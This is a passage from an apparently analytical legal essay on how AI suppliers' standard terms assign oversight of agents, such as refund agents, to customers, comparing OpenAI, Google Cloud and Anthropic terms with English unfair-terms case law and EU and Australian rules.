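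The strongest objection is that the supplier can't see the customer's systems, so it doesn't know whether the retailer recorded the right price for a kettle or whether clerks share a password. The Australian template releases the supplier from certain duties, including those on fairness, to the extent that the customer caused or contributed to the breach. It also doesn't require the supplier to oversee the customer's own refinements to the system. The refund contract could similarly make the retailer responsible for its order records and staff accounts, and the supplier responsible for displaying those records correctly and enforcing the gate.

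The division of responsibility should change if the retailer runs the gate in its own software, as it can with Amazon's return of control. The supplier would then promise to send every refund call to that software with the correct details, and the retailer would be responsible for blocking the payment.

### What a small customer can get

A shop that pays £50 a month for its agent is unlikely to get its supplier to sign this schedule. It usually won't get audit rights, a guaranteed stopping time or special log retention, so it should choose a product that already has the controls it needs most: an enforced approval limit, a pause button and an exportable log.

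The shop can test the approval settings during a free trial. It could set the limit to £1, place an order from a staff account, and ask the agent for a refund of £1.01. It should save the supplier's written answers and the relevant help pages, because both the settings and the pages may change.

The shop can also limit its losses without the supplier's agreement. If the agent pays refunds from a separate account that the owner tops up with £500 each morning, and that account has no overdraft or automatic top-up, a fault overnight can't cost more than the balance. Shoppers will have to wait for refunds when the account runs out, but most small shops could accept that. If the product has no approval limit, the shop can have the agent draft refunds and let the owner make the payments.

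## Supplier terms: how oversight is assigned to the customer

A shop that can't negotiate a contract accepts its supplier's standard terms, usually by clicking a button. Terms for AI agents typically make the customer responsible for what the agent does, and the supplier promises few tools for overseeing it.

### OpenAI's clause on agents

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have a short section on dots and "related agentic features". It applies to individuals and businesses, and it prevails over the customer's main agreement if the two conflict. The section assigns three things to the user:

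- **Responsibility.** The user decides what access, authority and instructions to give the agent, and is responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares.
- **Oversight.** The user must provide oversight that suits the task and "its potential consequences", which means telling the agent clearly what to do, limiting what it can do, and checking its actions and messages.
- **Payments.** The user is responsible for transactions, must monitor the accounts involved, and must promptly raise errors with the bank or payment provider.

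The oversight standard is proportionate, like Singapore's. It doesn't require approval of every action or specify whether review comes before or after the action. A weekly check might be enough for £5 refunds. But disputes about what was "appropriate" usually arise only after a loss, when it is easy to claim that more oversight was needed. A retailer that had sorted its refunds into tiers beforehand and recorded its reasons could defend its level of oversight better than one that had never considered it.

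Under the payments clause, the user takes payment problems to the bank rather than to OpenAI. That makes sense when a dot pays a shop twice, but it is less useful to a retailer whose agent has refunded the wrong shopper, because the bank may reply that the retailer's own account authorised the payment.

The section doesn't commit OpenAI to providing a confirmation prompt, an activity log or a pause button. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI states that Enterprise administrators "may be able to" see logs of how staff use ChatGPT, but this wording doesn't guarantee access.

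OpenAI comes closest to a promise in its main contract for businesses, the Services Agreement. In the May 2025 version, which it replaced in January 2026, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation "in all material respects". If the documentation states that a dot asks before paying, and one pays without asking, the customer may have a claim for breach of that warranty. OpenAI could answer that a help page isn't part of the documentation, or that one missed prompt isn't material. Its published confirmation rates for earlier agents were mostly a little above 90%, so it never claimed that the prompts were infallible.

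### From reviewing text to overseeing actions

OpenAI's older *Business Terms*, which were about text, made customers solely responsible for evaluating the output, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". The May 2025 agreement dropped the phrase about human review but kept the duty to evaluate.

Such a duty is easy to meet when the product is a draft email, because a person reads the draft and nothing happens until they send it. An agent that pays refunds does not pause for review unless somebody builds in that step. If the retailer runs the approval gate in its own software, the model's request for a refund arrives there as output, and a clerk can evaluate it before any money moves. If the supplier runs the whole agent, the retailer may not see a refund until after it has been paid.

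The newer section on agents at least tells customers to set limits and review actions. It is also slightly milder in one respect, since OpenAI makes users "responsible" for what dots do, but "solely responsible" for the actions they take through connected apps. A customer's lawyer could argue that OpenAI left out "solely" on purpose, so some responsibility remains with the supplier. This argument is weak, and it isn't available to Google Cloud customers.

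### What other suppliers require

Google Cloud makes the customer "solely responsible" for the actions of its agents, for deciding whether an agent suits the job, and for authorising its access to data and systems. The customer must also exercise "judgment and supervision" when using an agent in production, to avoid potential harm. Google Cloud first added terms for agents in April 2025.

Google's terms for its money-laundering detection service are more specific about oversight than its clause on agents. Customers of the service must have trained compliance staff investigate and evaluate the results, and Google can suspend a customer it suspects of failing to do so. The clause on agents doesn't specify who should supervise them or what training the supervisors need.

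Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its standard contract for businesses, require the customer to decide whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before using or sharing them. The customer is also responsible for all activity under its account. The terms have no clause on agents' actions, but this responsibility probably covers most of what an agent does under the account.

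Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), its contract with individuals, addresses actions more directly. It makes the user responsible for all "Actions", a term that includes operating software and interacting with other systems. The user also acknowledges that actions may contain errors or have unintended results, and that nobody should rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy.

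| Terms | Who must oversee the agent | Tools promised for oversight | Main limits on the supplier's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business (May 2025 agreement with the 2026 service terms) | The customer, in proportion to the task | None specifically, but the service must match its documentation | No indirect losses, and a cap of 12 months' fees |
| Google Cloud, business | The customer alone | None for approving actions, though some services have safety filters | No liability for the customer's use of outside services, plus a cap in the main agreement |
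| Anthropic, business | The customer decides where outputs need human review | None | No indirect losses, and a cap of 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, consumer | The user | None | No direct or indirect losses, and a cap of six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |

Other consumer terms are similar. *Express disclaimer* compared the terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four shifted risk to the user, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. Google capped its liability at the greater of $200 and 12 months' fees, and xAI at the greater of $100 and the fees paid. The comparison is part of Loyal Agents, a project to get suppliers to accept duties of loyalty to their users.

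OpenAI gives better terms to consumers in the UK and the European Economic Area. Under its *Europe Terms of Use*, it promises reasonable skill and care and leaves consumers' statutory rights intact. But an addendum for business use takes precedence over those terms. It excludes indirect losses and caps liability at the greater of $100 and 12 months' fees. A shopkeeper who uses a personal account to run refunds could therefore lose much of a consumer's protection.

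Large buyers can negotiate, though they may not be able to remove the duty to review. Anthropic can change its standard business terms on 30 days' notice, but under its version for US government buyers, the service-specific terms in force at the start of an order apply. The government version still leaves the customer to decide where human review is appropriate.

A retailer may get better terms from a smaller supplier that builds refund agents on another company's model. Loyal Agents points out that such a supplier can accept duties to its customers that the model's developer does not. The supplier takes a risk by doing so, because the amount it can claim from the developer may be capped.

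### A wrong £2,000 refund

Suppose the retailer has paid £50 a month for its agent for more than a year. A shopper claims that a £2,000 order never arrived. The courier's record shows that she signed for it, but the agent pays the refund anyway, and she can't be traced. The retailer asks the supplier to cover the loss. Four kinds of term make that difficult:

1. **A duty to review.** The supplier can answer that the retailer was responsible for overseeing refunds and should have caught this one. The retailer then has to find a promise that the supplier broke.
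2. **A statement that outputs are unreliable.** The retailer can't easily argue that the supplier promised a correct decision if the terms warn of errors and provide the service "as is".
3. **An exclusion of liability.** The business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic exclude indirect losses, including lost profits. The £2,000 itself is arguably a direct loss, but the supplier may dispute that. Google Cloud goes further by making the customer solely responsible for the agent's actions. It also disclaims liability arising from the use of outside services, which might include the retailer's payment provider.
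4. **A cap.** If the retailer overcomes all of this, it can recover no more than 12 months' fees under OpenAI's or Anthropic's business terms. That is £600, which leaves it £1,400 short.

The cap covers total liability, so it doesn't start again with each mistake. If the agent made ten such refunds in a weekend, the retailer would lose £20,000 and could still recover at most £600.

Even £600 is optimistic. Let q be the chance of winning the claim, L the loss, F the fees paid in the previous 12 months, and k the cost of pursuing the claim. If the retailer bears that cost whether it wins or loses, its expected recovery is

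q × min(L, F) − k.

With a one-in-four chance of winning, the claim is worth £150 on average, minus costs. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a UK customer that can't settle a dispute within 45 days has to take it to an arbitrator in Dublin, under Irish law, which would almost certainly cost more than £150. Realistically, the retailer can hope for a goodwill credit.

For a larger customer, the cap matters less than the other terms. A company that pays £5,000 a month has a cap of £60,000, far more than the refund, but it still has to show that the supplier broke a promise. Raising the cap wouldn't help if the contract makes the customer responsible for everything the agent does.

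Liability caps can be much lower for new features. For anything in beta or preview, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability to the lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees. Google Cloud's limit is the lesser of its usual cap and $25,000, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement excluded liability for beta services altogether. Suppliers often release agent features as previews, as Anthropic did with auto mode, so a customer should check a feature's status before letting it handle money.

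The customer's liability may have no cap. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer that built an application on OpenAI's services had to cover OpenAI's costs if someone sued OpenAI over that application, and the cap didn't apply to this duty. If the retailer's refund application sent one shopper's address to another and the first shopper sued OpenAI, the retailer could owe far more than the £600 it could recover for its own loss. The cap also had exceptions in the customer's favour, including for OpenAI's gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

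### Losing protection by ignoring safety features

Suppliers do accept some risks. OpenAI promises to cover business customers' costs (an indemnity) if someone claims that ChatGPT's output infringes intellectual property. But the customer loses this protection if it or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. Google Cloud has a similar exclusion, which also applies to customers who disregard Google's instructions. Anthropic's indemnity for business customers excludes some other claims, such as those arising from a customer's modifications, but has no specific exclusion for failing to use safety features.

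None of these indemnities would cover the wrong refund, because it doesn't involve intellectual property. Google Cloud's output indemnity covers "Generated Output", which Google Cloud defines to exclude an agent's actions. If an agent writes a product description that copies a competitor's, the indemnity may apply. If the agent finds the competitor's photograph online and publishes it on the retailer's site, Google could argue that the claim is about an action.

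The exclusion gives customers a good reason to leave safety features on. A supplier could reasonably apply the same idea to approvals by accepting responsibility for wrong payments unless the customer had turned off the approval step. But the wording would need to be narrower, because OpenAI's exclusion doesn't expressly require that the missing feature would have prevented the claim, although the word "relevant" may imply some connection.

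Suppose the retailer turns off notifications for small refunds, and the agent then pays £2,000 to a new card because the approval gate has failed. Turning off the notifications didn't cause that loss, so the retailer should keep its protection.

"Ignored" is even harder to apply to approvals. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command shown on their screen. A supplier could say they ignored a safety feature, but their approvals could also be evidence that the feature doesn't work well.

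### Fewer prompts, same duty

The duty to review in Anthropic's business terms has barely changed since January 2024, when the terms already included the same sentence about human review. Anthropic has since released Claude Code and made auto mode the default.

The customer's duty under the terms is the same, but meeting it takes more initiative. When Claude Code prompted for approval of every command, a developer who read the prompts was already doing the review. Now the company has to decide which commands a person should review, then write "ask" rules for them.

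The wording may also help the customer, because it requires human review only "where" that is appropriate. A company that left routine commands to Anthropic's classifier could cite Anthropic's published evidence that the classifier catches far more dangerous commands than people do. The company would have a much weaker case if nobody had reviewed a change to its live database, because Anthropic still advises people to check those changes.

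Individual subscribers are in a more awkward position because their terms require them to independently confirm Claude's actions before relying on them, but by default Claude takes most actions without asking. They can comply by checking edits afterwards, but that can't undo an action such as deleting a database.

OpenAI's section on agents is based on the premise that the customer decides how to use dots. But dots became available by default in ChatGPT Enterprise five days after OpenAI updated those terms, so a company that never made that decision may be responsible for agents it doesn't know its staff are using.

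A customer that dislikes a new default may have few remedies besides changing the setting or leaving. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to tell customers about any update that materially reduced the service's functionality, and customers then had five business days to give notice that they were leaving. OpenAI would probably argue that removing approval prompts improves the service rather than reduces its functionality.

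### The suppliers' case

Suppliers have good reasons for assigning oversight to the customer. The retailer knows that £200 is a large refund for a kettle shop, that its payment account holds £80,000, and that a clerk is on duty until five. It also chooses what the agent can reach and what the agent can do there. The supplier may know none of this, and it can't send someone to read each request. If the supplier had to pay for every mistake, some customers would take less care over the limits they set.

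Liability limits also affect price. Anthropic tells consumers that it wouldn't offer the service on these terms without them. That seems overcautious for isolated mistakes. If a fault in the product caused one customer in 100 to lose £2,000 each year, full compensation would cost the supplier an average of £20 per customer, about 3% of a £600 annual fee.

But software faults can affect many customers at once. If a bad update caused 10,000 customers to lose £2,000 each in one weekend, the supplier would owe £20 million without a liability cap, while those customers pay it £6 million a year. A cap of 12 months' fees would limit the bill to £6 million. This is a strong argument for some cap, even though only the supplier could have tested the update before releasing it.

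These reasons support making the customer responsible for its own choices, but they don't explain why it should also be responsible when the supplier's controls fail. If the retailer lets the agent pay up to £5,000 without approval, a wrong £2,000 refund is largely the result of that decision. If the retailer requires approval above £200 and the supplier's software pays £2,000 without it, the retailer has provided the oversight that the terms require, and the supplier's gate has failed. OpenAI's and Google Cloud's clauses on agents make the customer responsible in both cases.

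## English law: when an oversight duty becomes an unfair disclaimer

English courts usually enforce contracts between businesses, even lopsided ones. But they can limit a term that goes too far by interpreting it narrowly, or by refusing to apply it if it fails a statutory test of reasonableness. Either rule could help a retailer whose supplier made it responsible for overseeing an agent it couldn't control. Both rules are much older than AI agents, so applying them to a refund desk takes some guesswork.

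### Bristows' argument

Bristows explains why a customer may need this help. English law implies a promise of reasonable care and skill into a contract for services, and many suppliers replace it with a promise to follow good industry practice. Both promises cover how the supplier builds and maintains the agent, and neither guarantees that the agent will pay the right refund. A supplier that tested its agent sensibly may not have broken any promise when the agent pays £2,000 to a thief. Even if the supplier tested it badly, the retailer has to prove that the bad testing caused that refund, which is hard when the agent might handle the same message differently the next time.

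Bristows thinks the usual "no reliance" and "human oversight" terms still hold up for an agent that regularly hands back to a person. The firm finds it unclear how courts would treat those terms when an agent lacks such checkpoints, so it advises customers to resist sole responsibility for oversight in those cases.

This distinction is persuasive on grounds of fairness. A no-reliance term assumes that the customer can decide whether to rely on what the agent proposes. A clerk who reads a proposed refund has that chance, but nobody does if the agent pays it before anyone sees the request.

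The customer may also have no contractual right to override the agent in real time or to get the supplier's help with an investigation, as Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

### How the 1977 Act works

The *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977* is narrower than its name suggests. In contracts between businesses, it mainly controls terms that exclude or restrict liability, and it creates no liability of its own. If the supplier broke no duty, the retailer has no claim, however harsh the terms are. If the supplier did break one, three sections matter most:

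1. **Standard terms (section 3).** When a customer deals on the supplier's written standard terms, the supplier can't rely on a term that excludes or restricts its liability for breach unless the term is reasonable. The same goes for a term that the supplier uses to justify doing nothing, or doing something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected.
2. **Negligence (section 2).** No term can exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. A term that excludes liability for other losses must be reasonable, even in a negotiated contract. Negligence includes breaking a contractual duty to take reasonable care, so it would cover careless testing of a refund agent.
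3. **Reasonableness (section 11).** The supplier has to show that the term was fair and reasonable to include, given what both parties knew or should have known when they made the contract.

A contract that the retailer accepts by clicking a button is plainly on standard terms, but negotiation makes this less certain. In the High Court case *Pinewood Technologies Asia Pacific Limited v Pinewood Technologies PLC* (2023), a start-up that resold car-dealership software sued the supplier for about $312.7 million. Its director testified that the supplier had called the draft its standard terms and would change only the sales targets and territories. The supplier's solicitor produced drafts and letters to show real negotiation. The start-up tried to add an argument under the Act shortly before the hearing, but its claim still failed. A retailer that wins a small concession should therefore keep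 a record of what the supplier refused to change.

Section 11 tests whether a term was reasonable when the contract was made, so the evidence about human reviewers may gradually change what counts as reasonable. A supplier that signs now should arguably know that a person who approves hundreds of requests will miss dangerous ones, because Anthropic has published figures showing it. A supplier that signed in 2023 had less reason to know. The timing can also work against the customer. If an update removes the pause button six months after signing, the oversight term may still count as reasonable, because the button existed when the contract was made. The customer would do better to argue that removing the button broke the contract.

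### Exclusion or division of work?

Where section 2 applies, section 13 stops a supplier from avoiding the reasonableness test by narrowing its duty of care instead of excluding liability for breaching it. This partly answers a supplier who argues that "the customer is responsible for oversight" only describes who does what and doesn't exclude any liability.

In *Phillips Products Ltd v Hyland* (1984), the Court of Appeal considered a problem close to that of AI agents. A company hired an excavator that came with a driver. The owner's standard conditions treated the driver as the hirer's employee and made the hirer alone responsible for his work. The driver damaged the hirer's building. The court looked at the condition's effect rather than its form, treated it as an exclusion of liability for negligence, and found it unreasonable. The hirer hadn't chosen the driver, couldn't control how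 he worked, and had little time to arrange insurance.

An AI agent under standard terms is in much the same position as that driver, because the supplier provides it and the contract makes the customer responsible for whatever it does. The comparison isn't perfect. A retailer chooses its agent's permissions, and because it often uses the agent for years, it has far more time to arrange controls and insurance than someone who hires an excavator for a few days.

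The Court of Appeal upheld the same condition in *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), where a hired driver's negligence killed a third person. The victim's widow had already won damages from the machine's owner, leaving only the question of whether the hirer had to reimburse the owner. The court held that section 2 didn't apply, because the condition didn't reduce the victim's claim. By analogy, section 2 may not apply to a term that requires the retailer to cover the supplier's costs when a shopper sues, but it does apply to a term that prevents the retailer from claiming its own loss.

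In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a case about a surveyor's disclaimer, the House of Lords asked what duty would exist without the disclaimer. The retailer can test its contract the same way. Without the oversight term, the supplier almost certainly wouldn't have to employ someone to read every refund request, so to that extent the term divides the work. But a supplier that sold a £200 approval gate would probably have to take reasonable care that the gate worked. If the supplier uses the oversight term to avoid paying when its gate fails, the term excludes liability.

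However, section 13's rule about narrowed duties covers section 2 and some terms about goods, but not section 3. If the supplier drafts its promise about the gate so narrowly that a failure isn't a breach, and the retailer can't prove carelessness, the retailer has to show that it received something substantially different from what it reasonably expected. A page on the supplier's website promising that "you approve every large refund" would be useful evidence.

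### What courts have found reasonable

Schedule 2 to the Act lists factors for judging reasonableness. Better Regulation's *Schedule 2 "Guidelines" for application of reasonableness test* sets out the first three: the parties' relative bargaining strength and the customer's alternatives, whether the customer received an inducement or could have bought elsewhere without a similar term, and whether it knew or should have known about the term. Another factor, particularly relevant to oversight, applies when a term excludes liability unless the customer meets some condition. The court then considers whether it was reasonable, at the date of the contract, to expect that compliance would be practicable. "You must review each action" is such a condition if the supplier pays only when the customer has complied.

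The schedule formally applies only to certain terms about goods, but courts use it more widely. If a term caps liability, section 11 separately requires the court to consider the supplier's resources and whether it could have bought insurance.

Two software cases show how much bargaining power matters. In *St Albans v ICL*, a council bought a computer system to collect a new local tax. A software fault led the council to overestimate the number of taxpayers (Chowdhury, 2023, *Unfair contract terms*), so it set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL's contract capped its liability at £100,000, although it had £50 million of insurance. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL was in the stronger position and could more easily bear the loss. In 1996 the Court of Appeal agreed about the cap but reduced the damages, because the council had recovered some of the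 money from taxpayers in the year after the loss.

In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), by contrast, the Court of Appeal upheld the supplier's limits on liability. Watford, a mail-order computer company, bought a system to run its sales and accounts, claimed it never worked properly, and sued for about £5.5 million. The contract excluded indirect losses and capped the rest at the price paid, about £105,000. According to Pinsent Masons' *Watford Electronics v Sanderson*, the trial judge treated the contracts as a single package of goods, software and services. He found the limits unreasonable. The Court of Appeal overturned that finding because both companies were experienced, they had negotiated over the price and terms, and Watford used similar exclusions with its own customers.

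The cap that failed was nearly 8% of the council's loss, while the one that was upheld was less than 2% of Watford's claim, so the size of a cap relative to the loss is not decisive. A retailer whose supplier caps liability at £600 for a £2,000 loss would need to show why it couldn't negotiate or protect itself.

A later case may make that easier. In *Last Bus v Dawsongroup* (2023), a coach operator challenged a clause excluding the implied term that its coaches would be of satisfactory quality. RPC's *Excluding statutory implied terms* (2023) explains that the Court of Appeal looked beyond the companies' size and their long relationship. Bargaining power may be unequal if a customer deals on standard terms and can't find substantially different ones in the market, or if the term leaves it without a remedy. This could help customers of AI suppliers, whose terms on responsibility are very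 similar.

But Mishcon de Reya notes that the court left the question of reasonableness for a full trial, where insurance would also be relevant. Building Law Monthly's *Exclusion clauses* concludes that courts are unlikely to decide reasonableness without a trial, because it depends so heavily on the facts. A supplier therefore can't easily get the retailer's argument dismissed early, but the retailer may have to pay for a trial to establish it. For a £2,000 claim, the small claims procedure in England keeps legal costs down, if the contract lets the retailer use the courts.

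According to Travers Smith's *Liability*, limits on liability fail relatively rarely under the Act. A retailer therefore can't count on defeating one, though the firm thinks *Last Bus* may make the Act more of an issue for suppliers using standard terms.

Broad wording can also hurt the supplier. In *Stewart Gill v Horatio Myer* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that a court judges the whole term, including the parts the supplier isn't relying on. Suppose a term makes the retailer "solely responsible for every action of the agent, whatever the cause". Applying that term to a refund the retailer's own clerk approved might be fair. But the term also covers refunds that go out because the supplier's gate broke, and if that makes the term unreasonable as a whole, the supplier loses its protection in both cases. Separate, narrower terms reduce that risk and are fairer to the customer.

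### Contracts outside the Act

Section 26 removes the Act's limits from some international contracts that transfer ownership or possession of goods. An agent that a retailer uses over the internet probably isn't goods, but the section could apply to a package of agent software and card terminals. SCL's *Beyond UCTA's Embrace* discusses *Amiri Flight Authority v BAE Systems* (2003), about an aircraft sold with a maintenance package, and explains that the section can apply even when a contract also includes services. A retailer that imports terminals should consider buying the agent under a separate contract.

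The exception in section 27 is more likely to surprise a customer. Sections 2 to 7 don't apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it, and a foreign law would otherwise have governed. Without a choice of law, the law of the supplier's home country usually governs a contract for services. So if a British retailer buys an agent from a Californian company under a contract that specifies English law, the Act may not protect the retailer, even though the retailer might reasonably assume that it does. The position could be different if the supplier contracts through a British office.

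In the reverse case, the contract specifies foreign law but a court would otherwise treat it as English. The Act still applies if the supplier imposed that choice wholly or mainly to evade it. That is difficult to prove when the supplier has an ordinary business reason, such as a European headquarters in Dublin. Under section 13, a written agreement to arbitrate isn't an exclusion of liability, so the retailer can't use the Act to avoid an arbitration clause.

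### "A mere declaration of intent"

If the Act doesn't apply, the customer can still argue about what the contract means. The phrase Bristows quotes comes from *Suisse Atlantique*, a 1966 House of Lords shipping case. Lord Wilberforce reasoned that the parties can't have meant an exclusion to be so wide that it deprived one side's promises of all contractual force, because that would reduce the contract to a mere declaration of intent. The shipowner still lost. It claimed that the charterer had deliberately delayed its ship, but the court held that the fixed daily payment for delay covered its loss.

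*Kudos Catering v Manchester Central* (2013) is the customer's best modern example. Kudos had a five-year contract to cater at a conference centre, but the relationship ended in a dispute after about three years. The contract excluded the centre's liability for lost profits, which were almost all that Kudos stood to lose. A&O Shearman's *Restrictive interpretation of limitation of liability clause* (2013) reports that the Court of Appeal held that the exclusion did not cover a complete refusal to perform. Mondaq's *Failure to perform not covered by exclusion clause* explains that the agreement would have been "devoid of contractual content" without any sanction for non-performance.

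Courts have since kept this idea within narrow limits. In *Transocean Drilling U.K. Ltd v Providence Resources Plc* (2016), an oil company lost more than 27 days because the drilling rig it hired arrived with a defect. The contract made each side bear its own consequential losses, including the cost of idle contractors, but the trial judge let the oil company claim about $7 million for those costs. According to Brick Court Chambers, he accepted the argument that a literal reading would reduce the contract to a declaration of intent. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the rig owner still had real obligations and couldn't simply walk away from the contract.

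Out-Law's *Appeal court* emphasises that the parties in that case had equal bargaining power and that the exclusion applied to both of them. Standard terms for agents usually protect the supplier far more than the customer, so the retailer could try to distinguish its case on that basis. *Pinewood* makes this harder. CMS Law-Now's *Clear exclusion of liability leads to reverse summary judgment* (2023) reports that the court will enforce a clear exclusion even if it is broad or favours one side.

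The exclusion didn't cover one part of the start-up's claim, the roughly $897,000 it had spent on building reports that the supplier's software should have produced. The supplier appeared to accept that this was a direct loss. The retailer should likewise describe its wrong refunds as money that left its account, not as lost profit. The contract also had a liability cap based on fees from completed years, which the supplier calculated as £134,528 under one agreement and £0 under another. A customer whose agent fails soon after launch should check that its cap isn't close to zero.

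The most recent appeal concerned Virgin Mobile's promise to use EE's network exclusively. EE claimed that Virgin broke this promise by putting some customers on other networks, and sued for nearly £25 million in lost revenue. The contract excluded claims for "anticipated profits", and in February 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled against EE by two to one. Stephenson Harwood's *Loss of profits and exclusion clauses* reports that one judge in the majority didn't find the central issue easy to decide. Mayer Brown (2025) concludes that the ruling left EE without a meaningful remedy for the breach.

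Bristows is right that courts are reluctant to read a contract in a way that removes its core promise, but a supplier can often point to promises that remain, such as those about security, support or availability. The argument works best if the supplier provides nothing or the wording is unclear. If the agent works but makes expensive mistakes, the Act provides a better argument when it applies.

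### Four questions and three refund agents

Four questions help to distinguish a fair oversight duty from an unfair disclaimer:

- Could the customer see the action in time?
- Did it have the time and staff to judge it?
- Could it stop the action?
- Did it receive a lower price, or have insurance, in return for bearing the risk?

These questions are a synthesis, not a legal test. The first three combine the Schedule 2 factor on practicable conditions, the hirer's lack of control in *Phillips*, and Olga Mack's principle that responsibility should follow control and visibility. In Above the Law, Mack warns that a promise of "logs upon request" can leave a customer unable to reconstruct what happened, so a weak promise of records shouldn't count as a yes to the first question. The fourth draws on Schedule 2's reference to inducements and the role of insurance in *St Albans*.

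The answers differ for three versions of the refund agent, all under terms that make the retailer responsible for oversight.

| | Every refund needs approval | Refunds can't be paused | The retailer turned the gate off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it see the action? | Yes, before payment | Only in a log afterwards | Not beforehand, by its own choice |
| Did it have time and staff? | Yes, at a manageable volume | No, because payment is immediate | It could have, with a sensible limit |
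| Could it stop the action? | Yes | No | Yes, until it turned the gate off |
| Was it paid or insured? | Less important, since it can prevent the loss | Crucial | Perhaps, through faster service |
| Is the oversight duty fair? | Usually | Probably not | Usually, for losses the gate would have prevented |

Suppose every refund needs approval and a small shop has 40 a day. At 30 seconds each, a clerk can check them all in 20 minutes. If the clerk approves a £300 refund for a £30 kettle even though the screen correctly shows both figures, it is fair for the shop to bear the loss. The supplier did what it promised, so the shop probably has no claim for the Act to protect.

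That changes if the screen shows £30 and the software pays £300, because the clerk reviewed a different payment from the one made. Volume also matters. A supplier that knows one clerk will have to approve 10,000 refunds a day knows that careful review is impossible. But the retailer knows this too, and if it can shorten the queue by raising the approval limit, it would struggle to blame the supplier for the backlog.

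**Refunds can't be paused.** In this version the supplier controls the connection to the payment system and gives the customer only a log. On Friday evening the agent misreads the returns policy, and by Monday it has paid 400 wrong refunds averaging £30, a loss of £12,000. A manager who read the log on Saturday could have reported the problem but not stopped it.

Bristows' argument is strongest here. Nobody could reasonably have expected the retailer to oversee payments it had no power to prevent, and the supplier knew this when it wrote the terms. If section 2 or 3 applies, the supplier would struggle to show that the term was reasonable. The retailer must still prove that the supplier broke a duty, perhaps by releasing an update without testing it against ordinary returns policies.

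The supplier has some good replies. If the retailer could have disconnected its own bank account or kept only £500 in it, it had a way to limit the loss. The retailer may also have knowingly bought the cheapest product. If the supplier had offered the same agent for £70 a month instead of £50, with a pause control and with the supplier accepting responsibility for its own faults, the retailer saved £240 a year by refusing. If the expected loss from such faults was about £20 a year, as in the earlier illustration, the saving was far greater than the average cost of the risk. A court could reasonably treat that discount as an inducement, provided the supplier had explained the choice.

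**The retailer turned the gate off.** Here the supplier provides an approval gate set at £200, and the retailer disables it before Christmas to clear a backlog. The agent then pays a wrong £2,000 refund that the gate would have held. The oversight duty was practicable because the gate existed when the parties made the contract. The retailer gave up that control to work faster, so it should normally bear the loss.

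The customer should still be able to claim for losses that the gate wouldn't have prevented. It also has a better case if an update turned the gate off, if the supplier advised customers to disable it, or if the gate was barely usable because its threshold couldn't be set above £1, which overwhelmed the clerks with requests.

Both sides sometimes contribute to the same loss, as when the supplier's careless update makes the agent accept false claims and the retailer's disabled gate lets the payments through. In a negligence claim, an English court can reduce the damages to reflect the customer's share of the fault. If it assigned three quarters of the blame to the retailer, the retailer would recover £500 of a £2,000 loss, subject to any valid cap. Courts generally can't make this reduction when the supplier broke a strict promise, meaning one that didn't depend on taking care. A strict promise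 that the gate will block a payment is therefore worth more to the customer than a promise to use reasonable care in building it.

### Court decisions involving AI

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling about a business's chatbot, a chatbot on the airline's website gave a passenger wrong information about claiming a bereavement discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the website, and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. A retailer should expect a similar result if its agent wrongly promises a shopper a refund. Because the dispute was between the airline and its customer, the tribunal didn't have to decide whether the airline could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot, the question that oversight terms affect.

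The Californian case *Mobley v Workday* concerns a supplier more directly. A job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him, and in July 2024 a federal judge let him pursue the argument that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. The ruling was a preliminary one under employment law and did not decide whether the software discriminated, but it suggests that a supplier's contract with an employer may not protect it from claims by the people its software affects.

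Calling software an "agent" doesn't give it legal responsibilities of its own. In law, an agent is a person who consents to act for someone else and can be liable for the harm that results. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who regards an AI agent as a tool that a developer creates and a user deploys. DeMott thinks some rules about an agent's apparent authority could still protect outsiders. Mik doubts these rules are necessary, because the user of a tool can be liable without them. On either view, the loss has to fall on a business or a person, so the contract between supplier and customer remains important.

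### Consumers, small firms and other countries

The 1977 Act doesn't cover consumer contracts. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 does, and it makes a term unenforceable against a consumer if, contrary to good faith, the term causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The EU's directive on unfair consumer terms uses a very similar test. Someone who uses a personal agent to book a holiday therefore has better protection from a sweeping oversight term than a shopkeeper who uses the same agent for refunds. The shopkeeper may have no more bargaining power, but the law assumes that a business can protect its own interests.

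The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm caused by defects, without proof of negligence. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. If a defective agent destroys a customer's family photographs, the supplier can't rely on a term that made the customer responsible for supervising the agent.

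The directive won't help the retailer recover wrong refunds, because it doesn't cover a company's purely financial losses. It compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and loss of data that they don't use professionally. The bar on contracting out is still a useful comparison, because under EU law a supplier can no longer use its terms to avoid liability for the harm that defective software causes to individuals.

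The EU considered protecting some small firms as well. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding an article to the AI Act that would have made unfair terms non-binding when a company imposed them on a small business or start-up in a contract for tools, services or components used in high-risk AI. The final Act left the article out. It probably wouldn't have covered the refund agent, which isn't high-risk, but it could have helped a small company negotiating over a hiring agent.

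Australia gives small businesses much more protection. Its law on unfair terms covers standard contracts when one party has fewer than 100 employees or an annual turnover below A$10 million. A term is unfair if it causes a significant imbalance, would cause detriment, and isn't reasonably necessary to protect the stronger party's legitimate interests. The stronger party has to prove that necessity, which would be hard for a term that makes a shop responsible for stopping an agent it has no means of stopping.

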